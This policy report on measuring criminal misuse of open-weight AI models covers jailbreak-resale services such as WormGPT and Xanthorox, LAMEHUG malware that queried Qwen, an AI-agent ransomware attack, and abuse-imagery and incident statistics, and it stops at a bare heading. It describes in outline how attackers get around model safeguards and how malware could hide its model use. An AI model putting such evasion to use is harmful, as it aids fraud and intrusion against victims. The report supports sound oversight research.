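WormGPT and FraudGPT both went on sale in July 2023. WormGPT's sellers said it ran on GPT-J, an early open-weight model. WormGPT cost €60 to €100 a month, or €550 a year, according to Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025). In the Malla study, Lin and colleagues recorded a rise in listings for such services from two to 12 during July and August. WormGPT's sellers soon closed the project, blaming media pressure.

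CyberScoop reported that Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks had traced two later services, which other sellers also called "WormGPT", to xAI's Grok and Mistral's open-weight Mixtral. TrendAI, a brand of the security company Trend Micro, found that EscapeGPT and LoopGPT openly offered jailbreaks of OpenAI's models, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

In April 2025 the security company SlashNext described a more ambitious product, Xanthorox. SiliconANGLE's *Xanthorox AI emerges as a new malicious threat in cybercrime communities* (2025) reported that its seller promoted it as a self-hosted hacking tool. The developer claimed to have built custom models that ran on dedicated servers and did not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. SlashNext's evidence was thin. SC Media learned that the company had obtained screenshots and watched videos posted by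 the developer. The developer did little to hide. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes a public website with regular updates and contact through Discord, Telegram or email.

In February 2026 Google reported that this was false and that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini, connected by freely available software. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had identified. A government that believed the advertisement would have counted Xanthorox as a case of criminals running a powerful model privately, even though at least one AI company had records of its use.

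Xanthorox was typical of the market by then. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* concluded that at the end of 2025 the businesses that lasted sold jailbroken access to commercial models, despite repeated claims of independent "uncensored" models. SecurityBrief Asia's *AI crime matures as jailbreak, malware & deepfakes grow* (2026) reports that Trend Micro based this conclusion on underground services, malware samples and active attacks. The security company Rapid7 found a more mixed market in early 2026 that included fine-tuned open-weight models. Sellers offered subscriptions, private support and delivery through Telegram, much like legitimate software companies.

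### How many services use open-weight models

There is no reliable figure for the whole market, but researchers have traced some individual services.

| Service | Model behind it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J, open-weight | Sellers' claim only |
| Evil-GPT and WolfGPT (2023) | Two OpenAI Davinci models, closed | Source code |
| BadGPT (2023) | OpenAI's GPT-3.5, closed | Network traffic |
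| XXXGPT (2023) | OpenAI's GPT-3.5, closed | Page on the site that hosted it |
| EscapeGPT (2023) | Probably GPT-3.5, closed | Model name in network traffic |
| DarkGPT (2023) | Probably an OpenAI Davinci model, closed | Statement in its chat window; it stopped working when OpenAI retired the model |
| FreedomGPT (2023) | Probably Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, open-weight | Download link |
| Two later "WormGPT" services | Grok, probably the closed version, and Mixtral, open-weight | Cato Networks' investigation |
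| Xanthorox (2025) | Several commercial products, including Gemini | Google's investigation |

Six of the nine services that the Malla researchers obtained definitely or probably used OpenAI's models, and one probably used an open-weight model. The other two, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, relied on jailbreak prompts. The researchers also found 198 free malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where people build chatbots on existing models. They identified eight models across the paid services and free chatbots, and only two of these, Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored and Pygmalion-13B, had open weights.

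The study describes five services as using an "uncensored LLM", but that category includes OpenAI's Davinci models, so "uncensored" there does not mean open-weight. The sample is also small and old, and it leaves out services whose sellers took the money and delivered nothing, including WormGPT, the best-known service said to use an open model.

Uncensored open-weight models are much more common in services for sexual role-play than in services for hacking or writing malware. In their 2025 study of uncensored models, Lin and colleagues identified the models behind 65 web services that advertised uncensored chat. Of these, 52 offered at least one uncensored open-weight model. Of those 52, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered hacking or malware writing. The researchers searched for services advertised as uncensored, so 52 out of 65 is not an estimate for all criminal AI services.

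One of the role-play services, Muah.AI, disguised two open-weight models from the Dolphin series by renaming them "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". The researchers identified the models from users' discussions on Discord. Muah.AI had more than 14,000 active users and reportedly hosted some prompts involving child sexual abuse. It advertised on the ordinary web, so a government that monitored only hacking forums could have missed it.

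The same researchers also checked 16,106 listings from three forums and found 32 about uncensored open-weight models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to services like WormGPT. One user shared a script for a self-hosted "DarkGPT" and recommended four models for writing malicious code. These guides are more direct evidence of interest in self-hosting than chatbot advertisements are, but the researchers could not see how many readers followed the instructions.

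### Prices and customer complaints

The services in the Malla study cost from about $5 for a single purchase to $199 a month. A month of the most expensive service cost about half as much as a computer worm on sale for $399. Sellers also undercut each other. EscapeGPT's seller, for example, claimed it was both cheaper and better than WormGPT.

Lin and colleagues estimated WormGPT's income from public records of payments to its Bitcoin and Ethereum addresses. They found 84 payments between July 20 and September 12, 2023, and put the total at $28,325. That figure appears too high, because the payments came to about 0.24 bitcoin and 2.4 ether, worth roughly $10,000 to $12,000 at that summer's prices. The dollar amounts they give for the two currencies are close to the October 2023 prices of one bitcoin and one ether, which may explain the error. Either way, 84 payments suggest a small business,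 and some of the buyers probably received nothing.

Some forum users complained about criminal AI products. In Dupont and colleagues' sample, 50 threads mentioned 27 such products, but only WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkGPT came up in more than three threads. One user looking for "darkGPT" had been told that the versions on Google were all scams. Another said WormGPT had merely passed requests to ChatGPT with a jailbreak attached, which contradicts its sellers' claim about GPT-J. Hughes and colleagues quote self-described developers of a service built on GPT-J, who told forum members that a jailbroken ChatGPT could give them the same or better results.

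Sellers also offer direct access to closed models. Dupont and colleagues recorded one in June 2025 charging $80 for Google accounts with an AI subscription that normally cost $250 a month. Sophos, another security company, found sellers offering access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. This trade also attracts fraud. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in fake offers of Claude access in 2026.

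*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a market where researchers buy unofficial access to AI models because they cannot afford the official price or live in countries that AI companies do not serve. Sales of unofficial access are therefore a poor measure of criminal demand.

Prices could still be a useful signal. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for AI-made nude images of real people, because a high price may mean that safeguards make the images hard to produce. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for one image or $75 for 90. A falling price could mean that safeguards had weakened or that customers had learned to make the images themselves with an open model, so a government would need to find out which.

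### What forum members want from AI

Hughes and colleagues found much curiosity about AI but little evidence that it had transformed cybercrime. None of the 11 AI topics their software identified ever drew more than 100 new threads a month. The true numbers were probably higher, because the software failed to assign 44 percent of threads to any topic when they checked it on six boards devoted to AI. But when they read the threads, they also found no significant evidence of beginners using criminal chatbots successfully, either to learn or to build working tools. Discussion of these chatbots had declined since early 2024.

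Forum members had more success with spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, though these still took a lot of manual work. From January 2026, many adopted Claude for ordinary programming, such as building the websites and software that an illegal business needs. Such programming can help a criminal even when none of the requests look malicious.

After late 2024, forum members found that jailbreaks for closed models often stopped working within days. Some switched to sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models, which keep working on downloaded copies. But they found these models slow, demanding to run and generally much less useful than closed ones.

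Dupont and colleagues recorded a similar disagreement. DeepSeek came up in 17 of 61 threads about legal AI products, behind only ChatGPT, which came up in 32. Its supporters liked its weaker restrictions and the privacy of running it offline. Experienced members warned that AI companies monitor their users and cooperate with the police. A member of the Russian-language forum XSS replied that a self-hosted model would never have even 1 percent of the "speed, power and depth" of a commercial one.

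That objection is weaker now. The threads Dupont and colleagues studied date from the first half of 2025, and Hughes and colleagues' data ends in July 2026, before Moonshot and Z.ai published the weights of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best open-weight models still need expensive hardware, but it is harder for criminals to dismiss them as too weak. The earlier lack of interest is not evidence about these models.

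*All the Pieces Matter!* (November 2026) sorts posts about fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum, into six stages of a fraud. AI came up routinely when people discussed tools and skills. In the stages where they carried out the fraud and extracted the money, it came up only eight times in more than 1,000 recorded events. Criminals may use AI mostly for preparation, or they may not mention it when describing a completed fraud.

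### Why investigators see more AI than forum researchers

Security companies describe a faster change. In May 2026 Google reported, based on Mandiant's investigations and activity it had seen on Gemini, that attackers were moving from early experiments to using AI on an industrial scale. In July the security company Sysdig uncovered JadePuffer, a ransomware attack run by an AI agent. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), the agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on. It also made basic mistakes, possibly including a made-up Bitcoin address for the ransom.

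Google and Sysdig may be observing different people from those on the forums. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and excluded organized crime groups and state hackers. A skilled attacker has little reason to advertise a method that works, especially if publicity would help defenders stop it. Security companies see the attacks that somebody detects and have products to sell, so their cases may make AI attacks look more common than they are.

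Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were giving criminals a major advantage, someone would be selling it. Forum members have long traded scripts, guides and hacking services, but the researchers found no comparable trade in AI tools for running criminal operations. This is a good argument about ordinary cybercrime, where people can make money selling tools to beginners. It is much weaker for a ransomware group that earns more by keeping its methods private, and it hardly applies to someone who runs a free model at home and has nothing to buy or sell. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the trade may have moved to Discord or Telegram.

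### What a rise in forum discussion would mean

If forum members suddenly began discussing a new open-weight model, a government would learn that criminals had noticed it and perhaps which crimes they hoped to use it for. That could justify testing the model for those uses. But the government could not tell from the number of posts how many people had run the model, let alone succeeded with it. News coverage alone can cause a surge in discussion, and much of the talk about criminal chatbots has been speculation and requests for free access.

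Some of the posts may not come from criminals. Dupont and colleagues warn that undercover analysts have to post regularly to keep their cover, and may have written an unknown number of the posts in the study's own data. Automation could make this worse. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) describes DarkBot, a system of AI agents that draw information out of forum members. If several agencies used such agents to ask about the same model, researchers could mistake the questions for criminal demand.

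Police operations could also distort the evidence. Dupont and colleagues suggest that police flood the markets with fake AI products and plant stories about criminals whom AI had exposed. This might put buyers off, but some of the advertisements and complaints a government counted would then result from police operations.

A fall in discussion is just as hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues found that threads about criminal chatbots were largely replaced by threads about jailbreaking mainstream models. Threads about writing articles with AI also declined, but they think this was probably because people had worked out how to do it and no longer needed to ask. They could tell the difference only by reading the posts. A government that tracked only keyword counts would see a decline in both cases.

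Buying services and testing them avoids some of these problems, because it can reveal which model a service uses, whatever the seller claims. If researchers repeated the Malla purchases every six months, governments could see whether sellers were moving from closed models to open ones. One month's access to 14 services would cost less than $2,800, even at the highest price in the study. Some of that money would go to criminals, and the results would still exclude people who run a model only for themselves.

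## Intelligence agencies, police and abuse hotlines

People who run a model only for themselves can still leave evidence that a government can reach. Police can seize a suspect's computer, and an intelligence agency can sometimes break into one while the model is running. Hotlines that take reports of child sexual abuse imagery can see what some people made with a privately run model once they share it.

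### What investigators can see, and with what authority

| Route | What it can show about a self-hosted model | Usual legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted communications | Downloads and conversations about models, but not prompts typed on the user's own computer | Britain: a warrant that a judge has approved. US: a court order for people in the country, with looser rules for foreigners abroad |
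| Remote access to a suspect's computer | Prompts and answers as the suspect works | Britain: a warrant that a judge has approved. US: a judge's warrant in criminal cases |
| Informants and undercover officers | Which model a group uses and why, as far as its members know | Britain: formal approval from a senior officer. US: mostly the agency's own rules |
| Malware recovered from a victim | Requests to an outside model, or other traces in the code | The victim's consent |
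| Seized computers | Model files, saved prompts and finished images or text | Usually a search warrant; British police can also seize devices during an arrest |
| Hotline reports | Material that someone shared or uploaded | US companies must report abuse imagery they become aware of; the public can report it voluntarily |

Intercepting a group's messages is most useful when its members discuss their tools. But British law generally bars intercepted messages from criminal trials, so the public may never learn what an agency found in them.

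Most of these powers apply to a particular suspect or target. An agency can use them to learn how one group uses a model, but not how many other people misuse it.

### How investigators identified the model in LAMEHUG

CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's cyberattack response team, learned on July 10, 2025 that someone was emailing government bodies from a hijacked account while posing as a ministry representative. The emails carried malware that the team calls LAMEHUG. The team published its findings a week later in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025).

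LAMEHUG contained fixed descriptions of tasks in ordinary language. It sent them through Hugging Face's API to Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. The commands collected details of the computer's hardware, processes and network connections, and copied Office, text and PDF files from the user's main folders. LAMEHUG then sent everything to the attackers. CERT-UA also found at least two variants, including one with the filename of a supposed uncensored AI generator.

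Investigators could name the model because the malware sent requests to an outside service that hosts many models, and each request had to specify which one to use. Qwen's 32 billion weights would take up about 16 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, far too much to attach to an email, but the attackers could have run the model on their own server. The malware would then have contained the server's address and perhaps no model name. Since the task descriptions never changed, the attackers could also have generated the commands in advance and put them in the malware, which would then have looked ordinary to an analyst, with no sign of AI.

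LAMEHUG is a documented misuse of an open-weight model, although the model was not self-hosted. It is weak evidence of marginal risk, because programmers have long been able to write malware that searches folders and copies files. Generating new commands each time might help malware evade security software that looks for known code, but the added risk would be modest.

Anyone with a copy of the malware can look for the request to Qwen, which MITRE also records in its catalog of attackers' methods. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. That link is harder for outsiders to check. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out that CERT-UA did not explain it.

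Reports for a wider audience can also leave out useful details. On July 28, CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, published *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). It repeated the moderate-confidence attribution to APT28 but referred to "a large language model" without naming Qwen. A government relying on this statement alone could not have counted the case as misuse of an open-weight model.

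### What seized computers can show

A seized computer can provide the best evidence of self-hosting. Murtuza's tests suggest that some programs keep prompts only in working memory, so officers who find a computer running may need to copy its memory before they switch it off.

A prompt saved beside an image could also help show in court that the defendant made the image. This can matter because an American district court ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated child abuse imagery, but not its production, according to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such imagery and has it removed.

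Britain's new offense covering image generators requires proof of intent, which is harder to establish from a model file alone. Mai and colleagues describe a seized computer that holds an image generator but no prompts or pictures. Showing that the model can produce illegal images does not prove intent, because many general-purpose models can produce explicit ones. Prosecutors might instead rely on filenames or on how the model's maker advertised it. The researchers know of no prosecutions yet under laws of this kind in England and Wales or the United States, so courts have not settled how much evidence is enough.

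A suspect may also be able to make illegal images by combining files that are not abuse generators by themselves, such as an ordinary photo-editing model and an add-on trained on pictures of one person. Investigators can test whether a model learned from a particular known image, but Mai and colleagues consider these tests too unreliable for general use in court. The tests work better on small add-ons trained on few pictures, as many add-ons made for abuse are.

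Police could also record whether each computer they seize holds a local model, which would give a government a rare measure of self-hosting among suspects. The government would need a comparison group, because many people run models lawfully. For example, if examiners found models on 40 of 500 computers from password-theft cases and on 30 of 500 from unrelated cases, the difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The figures would also exclude offenders whom police never catch.

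### Public intelligence assessments of open models

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. In its assessments, "likely" means a 55 to 75 percent chance, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent, and "almost certain" means at least 95 percent. CERT-UA's "moderate confidence" is a different kind of statement, because confidence in intelligence work usually describes the quality of the evidence, not the chance that a judgment is true.

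In May 2025 the agency published NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, with several judgments that bear on open models:

- Most hacking groups, apart from the most capable states, were almost certain to focus on using or adapting commercial and open-source models.
- The release of capable open-source models likely made it easier for both attackers and defenders to build similar models and specialized tools.
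- Skilled criminals would highly likely focus on getting around the safeguards of available models and commercial security-testing tools, and sell the results as a service.
- Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, were unlikely by 2027.

The agency is less certain of its judgment about open-source releases than of its judgments about hacking groups and criminals. The open-source judgment concerns how easily people can build tools, not how often they have used open models in attacks. The judgment about hacking groups covers commercial and open-source models together, so a reader cannot tell which kind the agency expected to matter more. The forecast about criminals has held up well, since Trend Micro later found that the AI services that lasted mostly sold jailbroken access to commercial models.

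The forecast about automation looks less reliable since Sysdig uncovered a ransomware attack run by an AI agent, although the agent made basic mistakes, so it is doubtful that the attack counts as advanced. The NCSC had warned that AI was changing fast and that technical surprises were likely.

Recent official warnings are more urgent but mostly concern AI in general. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defense within months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict powerful hacking abilities to people with good intentions. His inference fits the short lag between open-weight and closed models.

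The NCSC's latest annual review includes *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in which the agency judges it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. The agency extended its forecasts to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November.

Officials support their warnings partly by citing the large number of software flaws that companies are now finding and repairing. But according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. The warnings are therefore stronger evidence of what the agencies expect than of harm that has already happened.

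### Why child abuse imagery is the best-documented misuse

The evidence about open models is much more direct for AI-generated child abuse imagery. The IWF, a charity, has legal permission to view and keep such material, and its analysts monitor forums where offenders discuss how they make it. *Harm without limits* (IWF, 2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for these offenders.

IWF analysts saw offenders warn each other against cloud-based models such as xAI's Grok Imagine for fear of surveillance and tracing. Some forums ban members who try to use such models for abuse imagery. This is good evidence that the privacy of self-hosting attracts at least some offenders. Members of hacking forums, by contrast, often decided that closed models were worth the risk.

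In December 2025, one dark-web forum offered 202 models, including some trained to reproduce the likenesses of known abuse victims. Many such models are small add-ons, which normally require access to the base model's weights. Such an add-on is therefore strong evidence that somebody has adapted an open-weight model for abuse, even if nobody can trace a picture to it.

The forums do not represent everyone who makes abusive images. Mai and colleagues cite a report that websites for making fake nude images of real people receive more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Some of these sites may run open-weight models, but customers use the sites as hosted services. Mai and colleagues also cite a study of such images on 4chan, which found that 55.8 percent of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. Many offenders may therefore be targeting people they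 know, and may have no contact with the forums the IWF watches.

### How the IWF classifies and counts imagery

IWF analysts decide whether an image is illegal and how severe it is. Category A is the most extreme, and category C includes sexual posing without sexual activity. British law treats an AI-generated image as a photograph if it is realistic enough to pass for one. The IWF then adds it to a list of hashes, digital fingerprints that companies can use to find copies. It puts illegal cartoons and other unrealistic images on a separate list.

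Analysts also have to decide whether AI made the image. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), their clues include obvious mistakes in the picture and statements from victims. Sometimes they know a victim from earlier imagery and recognize that the new scene never took place. A glossy look used to be another clue, but the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that it stopped being reliable in 2025, when many AI images looked like grainy, badly lit photographs. As models improve, analysts may mistake more AI images for photographs, so the recorded number of AI images could fall even as the actual number rises.

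The IWF's figures for 2025 show very different increases depending on what is counted. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) covers reports, each of which can include many images. Euronews gives a rise of 14 percent for images and videos together. The approximate 2024 totals in the table are calculated from that 14 percent rise.

| Realistic AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
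|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Up 26,385% |
| Images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Images alone | About 7,000 | 4,586 | Down about 35% |

The percentage increase for videos is so large because the count started at only 13. The growth is still serious, particularly since 65 percent of the AI videos were in category A, compared with 43 percent of other illegal videos. AI accounted for about 1 percent of the 449,298 images that the IWF recorded as showing child sexual abuse.

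The fall in images did not last. In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey, in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the numbers as 6,310 for the half-year, nearly three times the average rate for 2025, and 4,512 for 2025, slightly below the IWF's published total for that year. A single large collection can strongly affect such totals, because some creators produce many images of the same child.

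### Why the US total is misleading

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, the national hotline for child sexual exploitation. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 99 percent of them from companies. Federal law requires US companies to report suspected abuse imagery that they become aware of, but not to search for it. The hotline passes reports to police in many countries, and the FBI, Europol and Interpol also have access to reports or help distribute them. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 10 percent of industry reports lacked enough information to establish where the offense took place.

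Reports to NCMEC involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The total is misleading without the breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

| AI-related reports in 2025 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports about AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file, with no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| Reports too vague to classify | 133,000 |
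| Users trying to generate imagery from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse imagery that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made imagery | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as abusive chats | 3,000 |

Amazon had been scanning public material before using it to train models. According to Stanford CIS, a center that studies internet law, Amazon stated that none of its 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated imagery and that they concerned suspected matches with existing abuse images. After people reviewed the 1,098,047 items flagged over the year, Amazon concluded that 4,376 were abuse imagery and the other 99.6 percent were false alarms.

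The reporting form added to the confusion. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains that companies could tick the same "Generative AI" box for anything from old photographs in training data to newly generated images.

Without Amazon's reports, at least 330,000 remain, about five times the total for 2024. Some of that increase may come from better reporting, but NCMEC also knows of more than 275 direct victims identified in 2024 and 2025. Many of the offenders had direct access to the child.

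The US figures are a poor measure of self-hosting. Companies can report only the uploaded files and prompts they receive, so the 30,000 attempted generations almost certainly took place on hosted services.

### How often anyone can name the model

Neither hotline's headline figures show how much of the imagery came from open-weight models rather than closed ones. The IWF reports that an image file sometimes contains metadata listing the model, software and any add-ons used to make it. But people can remove this information, and those who share the images rarely volunteer it.

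Investigators would also need to check any model name in the metadata, because users can alter it. An intact watermark or a matching model on a seized computer would strengthen the identification. To compile statistics, investigators could record separately for each case whether AI made the image, whether they could identify the model, and what evidence they used. The share of cases with an unknown model would be as important as the share with a named one, since careless users are more likely to leave the metadata in place.

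### Questions that investigators do not ask

Intelligence agencies concentrate on their governments' existing priorities, such as hostile states and known terrorist groups. They are more likely to learn that one of these targets has adopted an open-weight model than to notice when someone with no ties to them does so. If an agency reports that most of the misuse it has seen involves states, the finding may partly reflect the agency's focus on states.

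Police concentrate on proving an offense. In a fraud case, they may need to show that the suspect sent the emails and received the money, but not what wrote the text. An examiner with a long queue of devices has little reason to identify a model unless it affects the charge.

NCMEC's figures suggest that even a specific question on a form may not be enough. Since October 2023 companies have been able to mark files as AI-generated. They marked just over 11,000 images and videos from 2023 through 2025, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. Companies may not have known or checked how a file was made. A government relying on their labels would have missed most of the AI material that NCMEC recognized.

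### What secrecy hides

The NCSC's public assessments include its judgments but not the intelligence behind them, so readers cannot tell whether its view that open-source models help attackers is based on observed use or on a reasonable prediction. A judgment repeated by several governments may look better supported than it is, since allies often share the same intelligence.

Agencies have good reasons for secrecy, since publishing an intercepted conversation could expose an informant or prompt a hacking group to change its methods. But secrecy prevents independent researchers from finding mistakes and companies from learning which models to prepare for. CERT-UA made a reasonable compromise in its notice on LAMEHUG. It published the malware's behavior and the model's name, which others could check, but not its evidence about who was responsible.

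Secrecy also limits what a lack of public cases can show about terrorism. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026) treats the first major AI-enabled attack as still to come and makes nine falsifiable predictions. The public record may leave out earlier failed plots, because police could stop one, find an uncensored model on a suspect's laptop and not disclose it until a trial.

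### Sharing findings with model testers

Investigators know which models some offenders use, while testers know more about what those models can do. In the United States, experts from the agencies take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. In Britain, Mai and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, consulted specialists in law enforcement and abuse policy and showed them a draft of their study. These examples show that experts talk to each other, but not whether agencies regularly tell testers which models attackers have been using.

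The law also limits what testers can do with this information. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to authorize organizations to test whether AI systems can produce child abuse imagery, but Mai and colleagues report that this arrangement is not yet in operation. The IWF has offered to run these tests. Its analysts see which models offenders recommend, so it would be well placed to choose which ones to test.

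The United States has no comparable exemption. Researchers there and elsewhere therefore test their detection tools on substitutes, such as lawful adult nudity, and can't be sure the tools would work equally well on real abuse material. Most outside evaluators thus cannot lawfully run direct tests for the open-model misuse that has the strongest evidence.

Agencies could share much of what testers need without opening their case files. A periodic list of the models found in closed investigations, with the type of crime and the number of cases, would help testers decide which models and derivatives to examine first. Agencies would have to leave out or combine rare cases, since naming an unusual model might reveal which investigation it came from. Testers could in turn tell police which files and logs each program leaves behind.

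## Incident databases and compulsory incident reports

Police and intelligence agencies keep much of what they learn private, but some cases become public through news stories, court filings and official statements, and several databases collect them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also require some AI developers to report serious incidents to a government. These records can show that AI contributed to a harm, but they seldom show whether the model had open weights.

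### How the public databases work

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on people to submit reports, mostly news articles. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in it. Just 123 named contributors made 84 percent of the submissions, and most of them submitted articles they happened to come across. The database therefore partly reflects what a small group of people read.

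The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules human editors use to decide what to include. Editors look for a specific event in which AI allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. This resembles the question of marginal risk, but the comparison is with no AI at all rather than with a different model. Editors record the date, what happened, who was harmed, the systems involved, and the alleged developer and deployer (whoever used the system). They do not investigate every allegation themselves.

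The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is larger and mostly automated. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it. Hazards are events that could plausibly have led to harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. OpenAI models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, then write each entry's details from three articles. The OECD does not independently verify the information.

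A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, covers controversies as well as incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that all three consist of incidents reported in the news media. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies the AIID's incidents by risk and severity. A case that appears in all four may therefore rest on a single news story.

### Why entries seldom identify an open-weight model

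The AIID's core fields do not include a model's release type. Editors name the model if a source identifies it, but can accept an incident without knowing the exact model. Under the guide, they should not infer the developer from a system's visual style or popularity. This rule is sensible because guesses would make the records more complete but less reliable.

As a result, filtering these fields is not enough to count the open-weight cases. An analyst would have to look up every named model and would still be left with entries that name only a product or a company. A study of AI companies' security policies, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), gives some idea of the difficulty. It linked 320 of the 1,130 pre-2025 AIID incidents it examined to the 47 AI companies it was studying. The rest could involve other companies or no identified company.

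Incident reports don't always identify the model involved, as one entry on the AIID's page for *Unknown generative AI tools* shows. In August 2025, scammers allegedly used a deepfake video, fabricated images and fake news articles to make it look as if Guernsey's chief minister had endorsed an investment. The authorities could warn the public without knowing what software had produced the material. The entry lists only general groups as developers, such as "deepfake technology developers", so the scammers could have used an open-weight model or a commercial service.

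The other entry concerns Cotton Sandstorm, an Iranian state hacking group that used AI in influence operations. The entry lists four products, including the voice tools Voicemod and Murf AI, alongside the unknown tools. But a product's name does not necessarily show which model the product uses.

Under the guide's October 2026 version, editors should replace generic "Unknown" labels with informative categories or leave them out. This makes the database easier to search, but it also makes incidents involving unidentified models harder to count, because the number of entries labeled "Unknown" could fall without anyone having identified another model.

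*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out an OECD reporting form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The system's name and version are optional, as is an item on usage rights that offers "open source/permissive" as an answer. Because that item is about the license rather than the weights, someone reporting an incident with a Llama model, which has open weights but a restrictive license, might choose a different answer. The OECD could add a mandatory question about whether the weights are open, with "unknown" as an option, which would at least show how often the people reporting incidents don't know.

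### What the counts exaggerate and leave out

An incident enters a database only if someone detects the harm, recognizes AI's role, records it and discloses it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it. Cases are lost at each step, as in the earlier example of 200 misuses. Mengesha and colleagues find that the databases favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread harm. Some AIID contributors use translation software to find cases reported in other languages, but misuse of an open-weight model in a country with little English-language coverage could easily go unrecorded.

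Deliberate misuse is especially hard to track, because attackers don't disclose what they use and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine whether AI-related cyberattacks or deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to people's exposure to them.

An incident database can contain many duplicates and still greatly undercount a harm. AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Yet they estimated from OpenAI's published figures and other data that chatbots had responded in this way in millions of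 conversations.

A single entry can also cover a lot of harm. One AIID entry describes San Francisco's lawsuit against 16 websites accused of making sexual deepfakes without consent. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months.

Changes in the number of entries may reflect journalists' interests. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides coverage into 14 themes and finds that each theme's share can rise, fall or come and go. Counts can also rise because more people use AI. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from 60 to 33 percent. The estimates were rough, and their model gave only a 59 percent probability that use had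 grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

No company could supply comparable figures for self-hosted models. If reported incidents involving these models increased, a government would struggle to tell whether the models had become more dangerous, more people were using them, or journalists were paying more attention.

Delays can distort trends too. One AIID entry concerns a Moscow organization accused of using AI-generated disinformation against candidates in the 2024 US election. The entry is dated December 31, 2024, the day the US Treasury announced sanctions, so a monthly chart would place the case nearly two months after the election. News articles about an incident can appear months or years later, so a government relying on them might learn of a model's misuse only after stronger models had replaced it.

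### What the laws require

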